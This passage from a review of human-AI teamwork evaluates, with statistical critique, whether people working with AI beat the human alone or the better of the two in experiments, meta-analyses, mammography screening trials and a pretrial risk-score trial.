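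The last column comes from a theorem about the two sets of scores. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less by relying on the better of themselves and the AI, but only 40% of team players score that low. However the individuals match up, at least 40% of them must have moved above 0.5. In general, the share of people who gain is at least as large as the biggest such gap at any score:

- share who gain ≥ maximum over t of [share at or below t without teamwork − share at or below t with it]

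The researchers conclude that at least 30% to 60% of individuals benefited, depending on the game. The theorem is sound, but it applies to the true distributions, and the researchers had to estimate these from groups of only about 21 people. The largest gap between two noisy curves is biased upward, just as the higher of two noisy averages is. Two groups of 21 drawn from the same distribution can show a largest gap of about 17 percentage points on average. The estimate also can't be negative, so three confidence intervals that exclude zero are not reassuring. The figure of 60.5% for the first game is too large for this bias to explain, but the other two are weak evidence that anyone gained.

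### Doctors and patients with language models

Most medical experiments use vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six vignettes. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

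The physicians' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not establish even weak complementarity. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done better alone than with physicians because the researchers had developed their prompt carefully, while the physicians wrote their own.

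A second trial of GPT-4 had a different result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage five patients, such as which tests to order and how to weigh the risks of treatment. Physicians with only conventional sources scored 35.7%, and those who also had GPT-4 scored 43.0%. The adjusted gain was 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), so the team passes the weak test.

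GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. After adjustment, the team scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, with an interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher. This result doesn't establish strong complementarity or show that the team and GPT-4 alone were equally good. The interval is wide because GPT-4 answered each of the five cases only five times. For the same reason, GPT-4's lead of 7.3 points over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, although the team's smaller lead over them was.

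Longer answers may also explain part of the team's gain. They tended to score higher, and the scoring gave credit for correct points without penalizing wrong ones. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.7). Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, but adjusting for time reduced the gain only to 5.4 points.

Members of the public did worse with language models than without them in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants read a medical scenario, then tried to name relevant conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and a control group did not, with 600 responses in each group.

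The control group's odds of naming at least one relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the language model users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). This held for all three models, so the teams failed the weak test and therefore the strong one too, whatever the AI alone would have scored. The control group did not differ significantly from any other group in choosing the correct care. Overall, 43% of these choices were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing.

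Other users have gained a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without, which clearly meets the benchmark for weak complementarity. For one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a language model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The model probably supplied the answer there, so the large gain doesn't show that the students added anything to the model's answer.

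Whether a team shows complementarity can also depend on which outcome is measured. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), a randomized trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, found no improvement in accuracy but a reduction in the time needed per case. A team like this shows weak complementarity on speed but not on accuracy.

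### The results side by side

The table below lists the experiments with enough information to judge the team against both benchmarks. "Not shown" means the team scored higher but the difference could be due to chance. "No" means the team scored lower, even if only slightly.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | Yes | Yes |
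| House prices, no photographs (error) | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 | Yes | Not shown |
| House prices, photographs (error) | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 | Yes | Yes |
| Distorted images, ordinary AI | 70.0% | 73.3% | 75.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Distorted images, specially trained AI | 70.5% | 73.3% | 85.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Video annotation (F1) | 94.5% | below 94.5% | 96.8–96.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Colored dots, AUROC 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% | Yes | Not shown |
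| Colored dots, AUROC 0.76 | 55% | 66% | 69% | Yes | Not shown |
| Colored dots, AUROC 0.89 | 53% | 66% | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Colored dots, AUROC 0.99 | 53% | 66% | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| Colored dots, AUROC 0.99, weaker AI | 57% | 55% | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| Stock ordering, person decides | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.534 | Yes | Yes |
| Stock ordering, language model decides | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.464 | No | No |
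| Diagnosis by physicians | 74% | 92% | 76% | Not shown | No |
| Patient management by physicians | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% | Yes | No |
| Naming conditions, public | higher than team | not needed | lower than human | No | No |

The many passes on the strong test don't show that it is usually easy to pass, because several of these researchers set out to produce strong complementarity. They matched the AI's accuracy to people's, withheld information from it or gave it unusually informative confidence. Nobody adjusted GPT-4 to suit the physicians in the two diagnosis and management trials, and neither team beat GPT-4 alone. The main exception is the stock-ordering team, which passed with a general-purpose language model that already had the algorithm's advice.

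### From short tasks to everyday work

Participants in these experiments usually worked for an hour or less, so the results can't show how people's use of AI changes with experience. Someone who uses an AI every day might learn where it fails, or might stop checking it. Their skill without the AI could also change, and with it the human-alone score that both benchmarks depend on.

The feedback is also unrealistic. Participants in the beer-review and colored-dot experiments found out after every answer whether they and the AI had been right. Doctors may learn that a diagnosis was wrong only months later, if ever, so they have much less opportunity to learn when to trust the AI.

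In addition, most of the AIs made many mistakes. They were wrong on 16% of the beer reviews and 34% to 45% of the dot animations. If an AI is wrong once in 200 cases, a person who checks 15 or 50 cases will probably see no mistakes, so an experiment of that length can't measure whether people stay alert enough to catch rare errors.

A vignette also leaves out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and written down what matters. GPT-4's score of 92% on its own therefore also depended on people, who had prepared the case descriptions. The patient management trial came closer to real practice by revealing information in stages, but its physicians still had about an hour for five cases and saw no patients. Hemmer and colleagues add that motivation and time pressure may affect whether a team achieves its potential.

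Trials in routine care can include these conditions. For example, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* analyzed 9,347 real patient visits in 2025, while the two GPT-4 trials with physicians used eleven written cases in total.

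## What the meta-analyses find under each benchmark

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone released *AutoAnalysis*, a successor to their 2024 meta-analysis in which AI agents do nearly all the work. The agents repeat the analysis on a schedule, so the averages change as researchers publish new experiments. In the October 26 run, teams met the weak benchmark on average, beating the human alone by g = 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), but missed the strong one, falling short of the better of the human and the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of about 5 points and a shortfall of about 3.5.

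### How AutoAnalysis finds and codes studies

The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Whenever the agents accept a paper, they look up the papers it cites and those that cite it, which had brought the total to 15,495 by October. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. The agents then looked for a readable copy of each, read it in full and accepted 420. From these they extracted 1,955 effect sizes, each one value of g for one version of a team on one measure.

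To qualify, an experiment had to measure how well people did a task with and without generative AI, and it had to appear in English in a peer-reviewed publication. Peer review takes time, so the averages reflect older models than the ones people now use.

The evidence that the agents do this reliably is limited. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, as what they call a sanity check. They also had an agent built on another company's model re-examine random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, where it disagreed because it could not get the text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. With samples of 30, the true rate of agreement on abstracts could be from about 73% to 98%, and up to about 10% of papers could contain such errors even though the check found none.

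Agreement is also easy to reach when most papers are irrelevant. Two agents that each accepted a random 15.5% of abstracts, the share that passed this stage, would agree 74% of the time. A sample of 30 would include only about 25 rejected papers, too few to show how many eligible ones the agent missed. If 3% of its rejections were wrong, it would have missed about 390 eligible papers, and a sample of 25 rejections would have almost an even chance of including none of them. Missing papers bias the averages only if their results differ from those of the included papers, and nobody has checked whether they do.

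### Most studies can test only the weak benchmark

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes (9%), from 54 experiments, come with a score for the AI alone. The rest can be used to test only the weak benchmark, which has data from 451 experiments.

The two averages therefore describe different sets of studies. We can't add 0.53 and 0.35 to conclude that the AI alone beats the human alone by 0.88, because teams in the 54 experiments may have gained more or less than 0.53 over unaided people. Researchers can easily include an AI-alone condition when the AI can finish the task without help, as with a written diagnosis. If AI is also unusually strong on these tasks, the strong test was harder to pass in the 54 experiments than it would have been in the rest.

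Leaving out the 8 of 54 experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still statistically significant (p = 0.004). The same check on the weak benchmark reduces the gain from 0.53 to 0.45.

Publication bias is a greater concern for the weak benchmark. Smaller experiments report larger gains over the human alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. One standard correction for this added no missing studies, but the researchers say this doesn't settle the question. They had found the same pattern in 2024, but neither meta-analysis found a significant one for the strong benchmark.

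### The 2024 results

For the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found 5,126 papers published from January 2020 to June 2023, of which 74 qualified. They included only experiments that tested humans alone, AI alone, and the two together, so the averages for both benchmarks come from the same 106 experiments.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Any kind, mostly not generative | Generative only |
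| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes, weak benchmark | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team minus human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes, strong benchmark | 370 | 171 |
| Team minus better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is evidence that the pattern is common. However, they are not fully independent, because the same three researchers designed both meta-analyses and used the same statistical model.

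The teams in the 2024 meta-analysis also beat the AI alone by 0.30 on average, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. As in the earlier two-experiment example, teams can beat the AI alone on average and still do worse on average than the better member of each team.

Vaccaro and colleagues then split the results by whether the human or the AI performed better alone and by type of task. In decision tasks, people chose from a set of options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work, such as text or an image.

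| | Effect sizes | Team minus human alone | Team minus AI alone | Team minus better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

When the human was better than the AI, the weak and strong tests both compared the team with the unaided human, so 0.40 and 0.46 are two estimates of the same gain. They differ only because of how the statistical model pools the data. When the researchers analyzed these experiments separately, both estimates were 0.39. The gain of 0.46 is also less remarkable because AI improved people's scores in both groups of experiments, and improved them more when the AI was better. Teams in that second group failed the strong test because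 they had to beat the AI instead of the unaided human.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the split is not strong evidence for it. Even people with poor judgment about when to follow advice can gain a little from it, and a small gain is enough when they only have to beat their own unaided score.

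The difference between task types may have the same cause. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation suits teams because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But on creation tasks the teams beat the AI alone by about twice as much as they beat the human alone, so the human was probably the better member in most of them. On most decision tasks the AI was probably better. The 34 effect sizes for creation are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of who was better at it.

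Results against the better member also improved over time, from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues see as a possible sign of progress. However, the gain over the human alone stayed at about 0.6 from 2020 to 2022, while the gain over the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. Later experiments apparently used AIs that were weaker relative to people, which makes the strong test easier to pass even if teamwork doesn't improve. The average of −0.35 for generative AI does not indicate that the upward trend continued.

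### Which patterns recur with generative AI

As in 2024, teams in AutoAnalysis gained more over the human alone when the AI was the better member (p = 0.007). When the human was better, teams in the new data did not outperform the human alone, and therefore the better member, by a wide margin. The 2024 finding that teams do well in this case does not clearly recur.

The AI's lead over people was much larger on decision tasks than on creation tasks, where AI and people performed about equally. This fits the view that the type of task matters mainly because it affects the accuracy gap between AI and people. AutoAnalysis does not report that creation tasks now pass the strong test.

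Dividing the work looks more promising than it did in 2024, when only four effect sizes came from experiments that gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task. Their average against the better member was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. They came from three experiments:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
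- An AI labeled the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI summarized posts and people edited the summaries. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's own summaries (4.7) but worse than those people wrote without it (5.8).

AutoAnalysis finds that experiments with a division of labor show larger gains over the human alone (p = 0.005) and better results relative to the better of the human and the AI alone (p = 0.031). It tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is weak evidence. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in ways the analysis doesn't account for.

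In the later meta-analysis, the gain over the human alone was larger when the AI explained its answers and smaller when the participants were crowdworkers. Neither factor made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis.

### Meta-analyses of creativity and medicine

Narrower meta-analyses have the same gap. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants, on tasks such as writing stories and finding unusual uses for everyday objects. Work by people using generative AI was more creative than work by people without it (g = 0.27). The AI alone was about as creative as people alone (g = −0.05, not significantly different).

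No study in this meta-analysis compared the team with the AI alone, so the figures suggest strong complementarity but don't test it. If the AI and the human are equally creative and the team beats the human, the team should beat the AI too. But the averages for these two comparisons again come from partly different studies, since some compared only AI with people and others compared only assisted people with unaided people.

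Holzner and colleagues also found that AI made people's ideas much more alike (g = −0.86 for diversity). The teams therefore pass the weak test for the creativity of each idea but not for the variety of the set. For a company that wants many different ideas to choose from, the loss of variety could outweigh the gain in creativity.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with a language model scored an average of 4.9 points higher than those without (95% interval 0.65 to 9.12). The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new setting would fall, runs from −32 to 41 points, so the average is statistically significant but gives very little indication of the effect at another hospital. In studies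 that also tested the AI alone, the teams did not consistently beat it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* that, across 52 clinical studies, AI improved clinicians' performance, but teams rarely beat both the clinician and the AI working alone. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time.

### Feedback and explanations

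One objection to the negative averages is that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded how each experiment in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis was set up. Participants typically had one session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included outcome feedback, meaning that participants were told the right answer after a case or a block of cases. These ten supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

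Berger and colleagues then compared results against the better member with and without feedback:

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

The figures in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Both intervals for experiments with feedback include zero, so the re-analysis does not establish that these teams achieve strong complementarity. The clearest result is that teams fell short of strong complementarity when the AI gave explanations and participants were not told whether it had been right. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

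These are correlations between studies. None of the experiments randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only four of the ten papers with feedback used explanations. One of those four was by Bansal and colleagues, who also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which made the strong test easier to pass.

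Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each factor from the 2024 meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the results never changed. But those factors record only whether the human or the AI was better, not by how much, so a near tie like the one on the beer reviews counts the same as a clear lead for the AI. Berger and colleagues also list 172 effect sizes with explanations where Vaccaro and colleagues list 142 in the same data.

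In the three experiments with published case-by-case data, participants followed a better AI more often over time if something in the task indicated when it was reliable. This learning can close the gap with the AI, but to beat it, people also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

The link AutoAnalysis found between explanations and larger gains concerns the weak benchmark, so it doesn't contradict the re-analysis. An explanation that persuades people to accept more of a good AI's answers will raise their scores above those of unaided people. If it also persuades them to accept the AI's wrong answers, they still won't beat the AI.

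### Does a negative average mean "do not combine"?

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude from the 2024 average that the human alone or the AI alone would have been better than the teams in these studies, on the outcomes researchers measured. They add that this doesn't make combining humans and AI a bad idea. The average is a poor guide to any particular team, partly because results vary so much.

Meta-analysts often describe this variation with I², the share of the differences between results that is not due to sampling error. In both meta-analyses, I² is above 90% for both benchmarks. This shows that the true effects differ, but not by how much, because I² also rises when studies have more participants. The standard deviation of the true effects does measure how much they differ. In the 2024 data, it is about 1.09 for comparisons with the better member and 0.63 for comparisons with the human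 alone.

If the true effects follow a normal distribution, these figures give a rough idea of how often teams pass each test:

| Experiments in the 2024 data | Pass the weak test | Pass the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84% | 42% |
| AI better alone | not calculated | 32% |
| Human better alone | 71% | 71% |

The estimate of 42% is close to the share observed in the experiments. Of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks, 44% were above zero when the team was compared with its better member, though some of those will have been due to chance. The interval of −0.39 to −0.07 is for the average effect, so it does not mean that nearly all teams fall short.

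The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was better than the human in 67% of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis. Weighting the averages for the AI-better and human-better cases by their shares gives 0.67 × (−0.54) + 0.33 × 0.46 = −0.21, close to the published −0.23. If the human had been better in 67% of cases, the result would be about +0.13, and it would be zero if the AI were better in 46%. Nobody chose these experiments to represent the tasks people do at work. In 65 of the 370 effect sizes, the AI was a mock-up, so the researchers chose its accuracy.

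By the same arithmetic, as models improve and more tasks move into the group where the AI is better, the average against the better member should fall, even if people become no worse at using AI. The average against the human alone may rise at the same time.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 evidence, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Given the estimate of 32%, a similar arrangement with a more accurate AI is more likely to fall short than not. The estimate is much less informative about fixed combination rules or a division of labor, which were rare or absent in these experiments. Berger and colleagues coded all 370 effect sizes as coming from laboratory or online settings rather than ordinary work.

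The 2024 meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that the human or the AI can't do alone, because it requires a score for each working alone. Suppose a nurse can take an ultrasound scan but not interpret it, while an AI can interpret the scan but not take it. Together they can produce a diagnosis that neither could produce alone, a clear case of strong complementarity. AutoAnalysis requires a human-alone score even for the weak benchmark, so it would exclude this team too. If such tasks are common, both meta-analyses underestimate how often people and AI do better together.

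## Field trials and systems in use

Field trials usually compare the human-AI team with current practice at the hospital or court considering AI. That practice may involve more than one person. Swedish breast cancer screening, for example, uses two radiologists. A trial can therefore show whether the team improves on current practice without testing weak or strong complementarity exactly as defined above.

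### Reader studies

Makers of diagnostic software often test it first in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret stored images with and without the software. Comparing the two conditions tests for weak complementarity. The US FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers such studies for software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, says manufacturers should also test diagnostic software on its own. If the reader study and the standalone test use the same images, together they supply all three scores needed for the strong benchmark.

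The mix of images is also unusual. Screening finds cancer in only about 5 of every 1,000 women, so an ordinary sample would need to be very large to include many cancers. Researchers can add extra cases of disease instead, but the Digital Medicine Society warns in its summary of the FDA guidance that such sets need careful design to avoid bias. Clinicians who expect many cancers may look harder than usual, so the effect in routine use remains unknown.

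### ScreenTrustCAD: four ways to read a mammogram

In Sweden, two radiologists read each screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without seeing each other's verdicts. If either flags it, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The ScreenTrustCAD trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), added an AI as a third independent reader at a Stockholm hospital and included 55,581 women. If any of the three readers flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's output as they did so.

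Because all three readers assessed every mammogram, the researchers could compare four sets of first readers:

| First readers | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists (p = 0.017) and led to 73 fewer recalls, so this team improved on current practice in both detection and recalls. It also found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but that comparison is less informative because a team that flags everything either member flags can't miss a cancer that one of them would have caught. Such a team also raises more false alarms. Adding the radiologist to the AI led to 695 more recalls, or about 46 for each extra cancer. Whether this team is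 better than the AI alone depends on how many extra recalls are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

The main results include no score for one radiologist alone, so they don't show how much the AI adds to one person's work. The AI-alone strategy also still needed people, since radiologists discussed all 3,162 mammograms that the AI flagged. Subtracting the rows of the table from one another shows how they treated flags from different readers:

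| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 | 22% |
| Only one or both radiologists | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 | 3% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 | 29% |

The radiologists dismissed 95% of the cases that only the AI flagged. Dembrower et al. suspect the radiologists were inclined to do so because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. If so, the trial underestimates how many cancers the AI could find. It may also underestimate recalls under the AI-alone strategy, because the radiologists might have dismissed fewer of the AI's flags without those colleagues' verdicts.

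ScreenTrustCAD can't show which strategy misses the fewest cancers. Women whom no reader flagged had no biopsy, and if cancer appears in one of them later, all four strategies missed it.

### Non-inferiority and saved labor

The AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists, and the trial still counted this as a success. Its main aim was to show non-inferiority, which means that a new practice is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Let R be the number of cancers found by the new practice divided by the number found by the old one, and let m be the margin. The new practice is non-inferior if:

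- lower end of the 95% interval for R > 1 − m

ScreenTrustCAD compared the number of cancers found by AI alone with the number found by two radiologists. The ratio was 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. The non-inferiority margin was 15%, so the AI passed because the lower end of the interval was above 0.85. The result is still compatible with the AI finding 7% fewer cancers than the radiologists. Non-inferiority is a stronger finding than "no significant difference", which a small trial can report even when the new practice is much worse.

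Choosing the margin means judging how much loss is acceptable. A loss of 15% would have been about 37 of the 250 cancers. Dembrower and colleagues based the figure on an earlier study, in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists were 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. This shows that screening programs already tolerate differences of that size, but not that patients should accept a further loss. Losses can also accumulate, so two successive changes that each lose 15% would together lose 28%.

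A non-inferior team that fails the tests for both weak and strong complementarity may still be worth adopting if it saves work. In a population of 100,000 women, replacing one radiologist with AI saves 100,000 of the 200,000 first readings and adds 1,562 discussions. If each discussion took as much radiologist time as ten readings, 84% of the saving would remain. Radiologists are scarce, so a hospital can use that time for other patients.

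The same argument applies to the second radiologist, since using the AI alone would save all 200,000 readings. Dembrower and colleagues note that doctors would then never see most mammograms, which raises questions about medical responsibility, public acceptance and the training of radiologists. They also think the AI should be able to take account of earlier mammograms and symptoms before it reads alone. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, the Karolinska Institute replaced one of the two radiologists in its double reading with the AI in 2023 and kept the other.

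### MASAI: AI decides how many radiologists read

MASAI, another Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) present its latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI-supported group had 53,043 women and the standard group 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

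The AI gave each mammogram in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so their readings were not independent of the AI, unlike the first readings in ScreenTrustCAD.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
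| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the second from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the last two from epocrates. An interval cancer is one found after a clear screening and before the next is due. MASAI can compare these cancers because each woman had only one kind of reading.

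The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 19% more. AI-supported reading was therefore non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, did improve significantly (p = 0.031). In the AI-supported group it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a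 real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from the next round of screening would be better evidence.

AI-supported reading reduced the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that this could relieve pressure on radiologists and might shorten waiting times.

MASAI uses two radiologists without AI as its reference point. The trial doesn't test strong complementarity because it had no AI-alone group. It also had no group with a single unaided radiologist, and it can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of choosing which mammograms get a second reading.

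*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's AI with a single radiologist, the first reader, on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%) but within a 5% margin. Both sensitivities are lower than MASAI's, partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which adds cancers that may not have been visible at screening. Beating the first reader is easier than beating two readers who can correct each other.

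When the researchers ran the same AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new mammograms differed enough to require a new threshold for flagging. Software updates can also change the AI's scores. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, version 2.1 would send more cancers to two radiologists, so the trial's results may not hold exactly for the software now on sale.

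### Pretrial risk scores

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the judge the PSA in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

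In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used 1,891 first arrests from this trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone, although the PSA never made a decision by itself. They count it as an error to release someone who is then rearrested, or to require bail from someone who would not have been rearrested if released. The second kind of error can't be observed, because nobody knows what someone who had to post bail would have done after an unconditional release.

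Random assignment makes it possible to measure the difference in errors anyway. Here is an invented example, per 100 people:

| | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released, not rearrested | 60 | 57 |
| Released, rearrested | 15 | 13 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 30 |

Since the groups are random, about the same number of people in each would stay out of trouble if released. The judge with the PSA released three fewer of them, so three more must have received unnecessary bail. Two fewer people were released and then rearrested. The PSA therefore added one error per 100 people, even though the total number of errors in each group is unknown. In general:

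- change in errors = change in releases followed by rearrest − change in releases without rearrest

The method assumes that the PSA affects people's behavior only through the judge's decision, and that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who learns from the PSA which kinds of cases are risky might use that knowledge in hearings where the PSA isn't provided, which would make its effect look smaller.

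For the PSA alone, the researchers can only calculate a range. They know what it recommended in every case, including those where the judge decided without seeing it:

| | PSA recommends release | PSA recommends bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 54.1% | 20.7% |
| Judge requires bail | 9.4% | 15.8% |

Only cases where the judge and the PSA disagreed affect the comparison. When the judge released someone against the PSA's recommendation, the outcome shows which of them was right. The outcome is unknown when the judge required bail and the PSA recommended release, which happened in 9.4% of cases where the judge did not see the PSA. The PSA's result is best if none of these people would have been rearrested and worst if all of them would have been. Using these cases alone, the two results would differ by 18.8 percentage points. The unknown share was 7.4% in hearings where the judge saw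 the PSA, and combining the two groups narrows the range to 15 points or less.

Seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly change the number of errors, so the trial doesn't establish weak complementarity. The PSA alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, whether or not the judge saw it. Llama 3, a language model given the same inputs as the PSA, would have done so too.

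Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is. For new crimes, the judge alone is clearly better only if one unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by rearrest. At lower weights, the range of estimates is too wide to tell which is better. The evidence against the PSA is stronger for missed court dates and violent crime. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the PSA alone would make significantly more errors on both, even if the two kinds of error counted equally.

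These figures come from interim data. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the PSA reduced release without bail from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, and missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

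Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the lack of a large effect in Dane County. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and bail may deter few people. They estimate that only about 5% would misbehave after a simple release but not after bail. If so, even a perfect prediction of who would be rearrested could not have prevented many crimes. A team could then pass both tests for complementarity on accuracy without improving what happens after the hearing. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on AI in criminal courts and also finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

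### Measuring added risk

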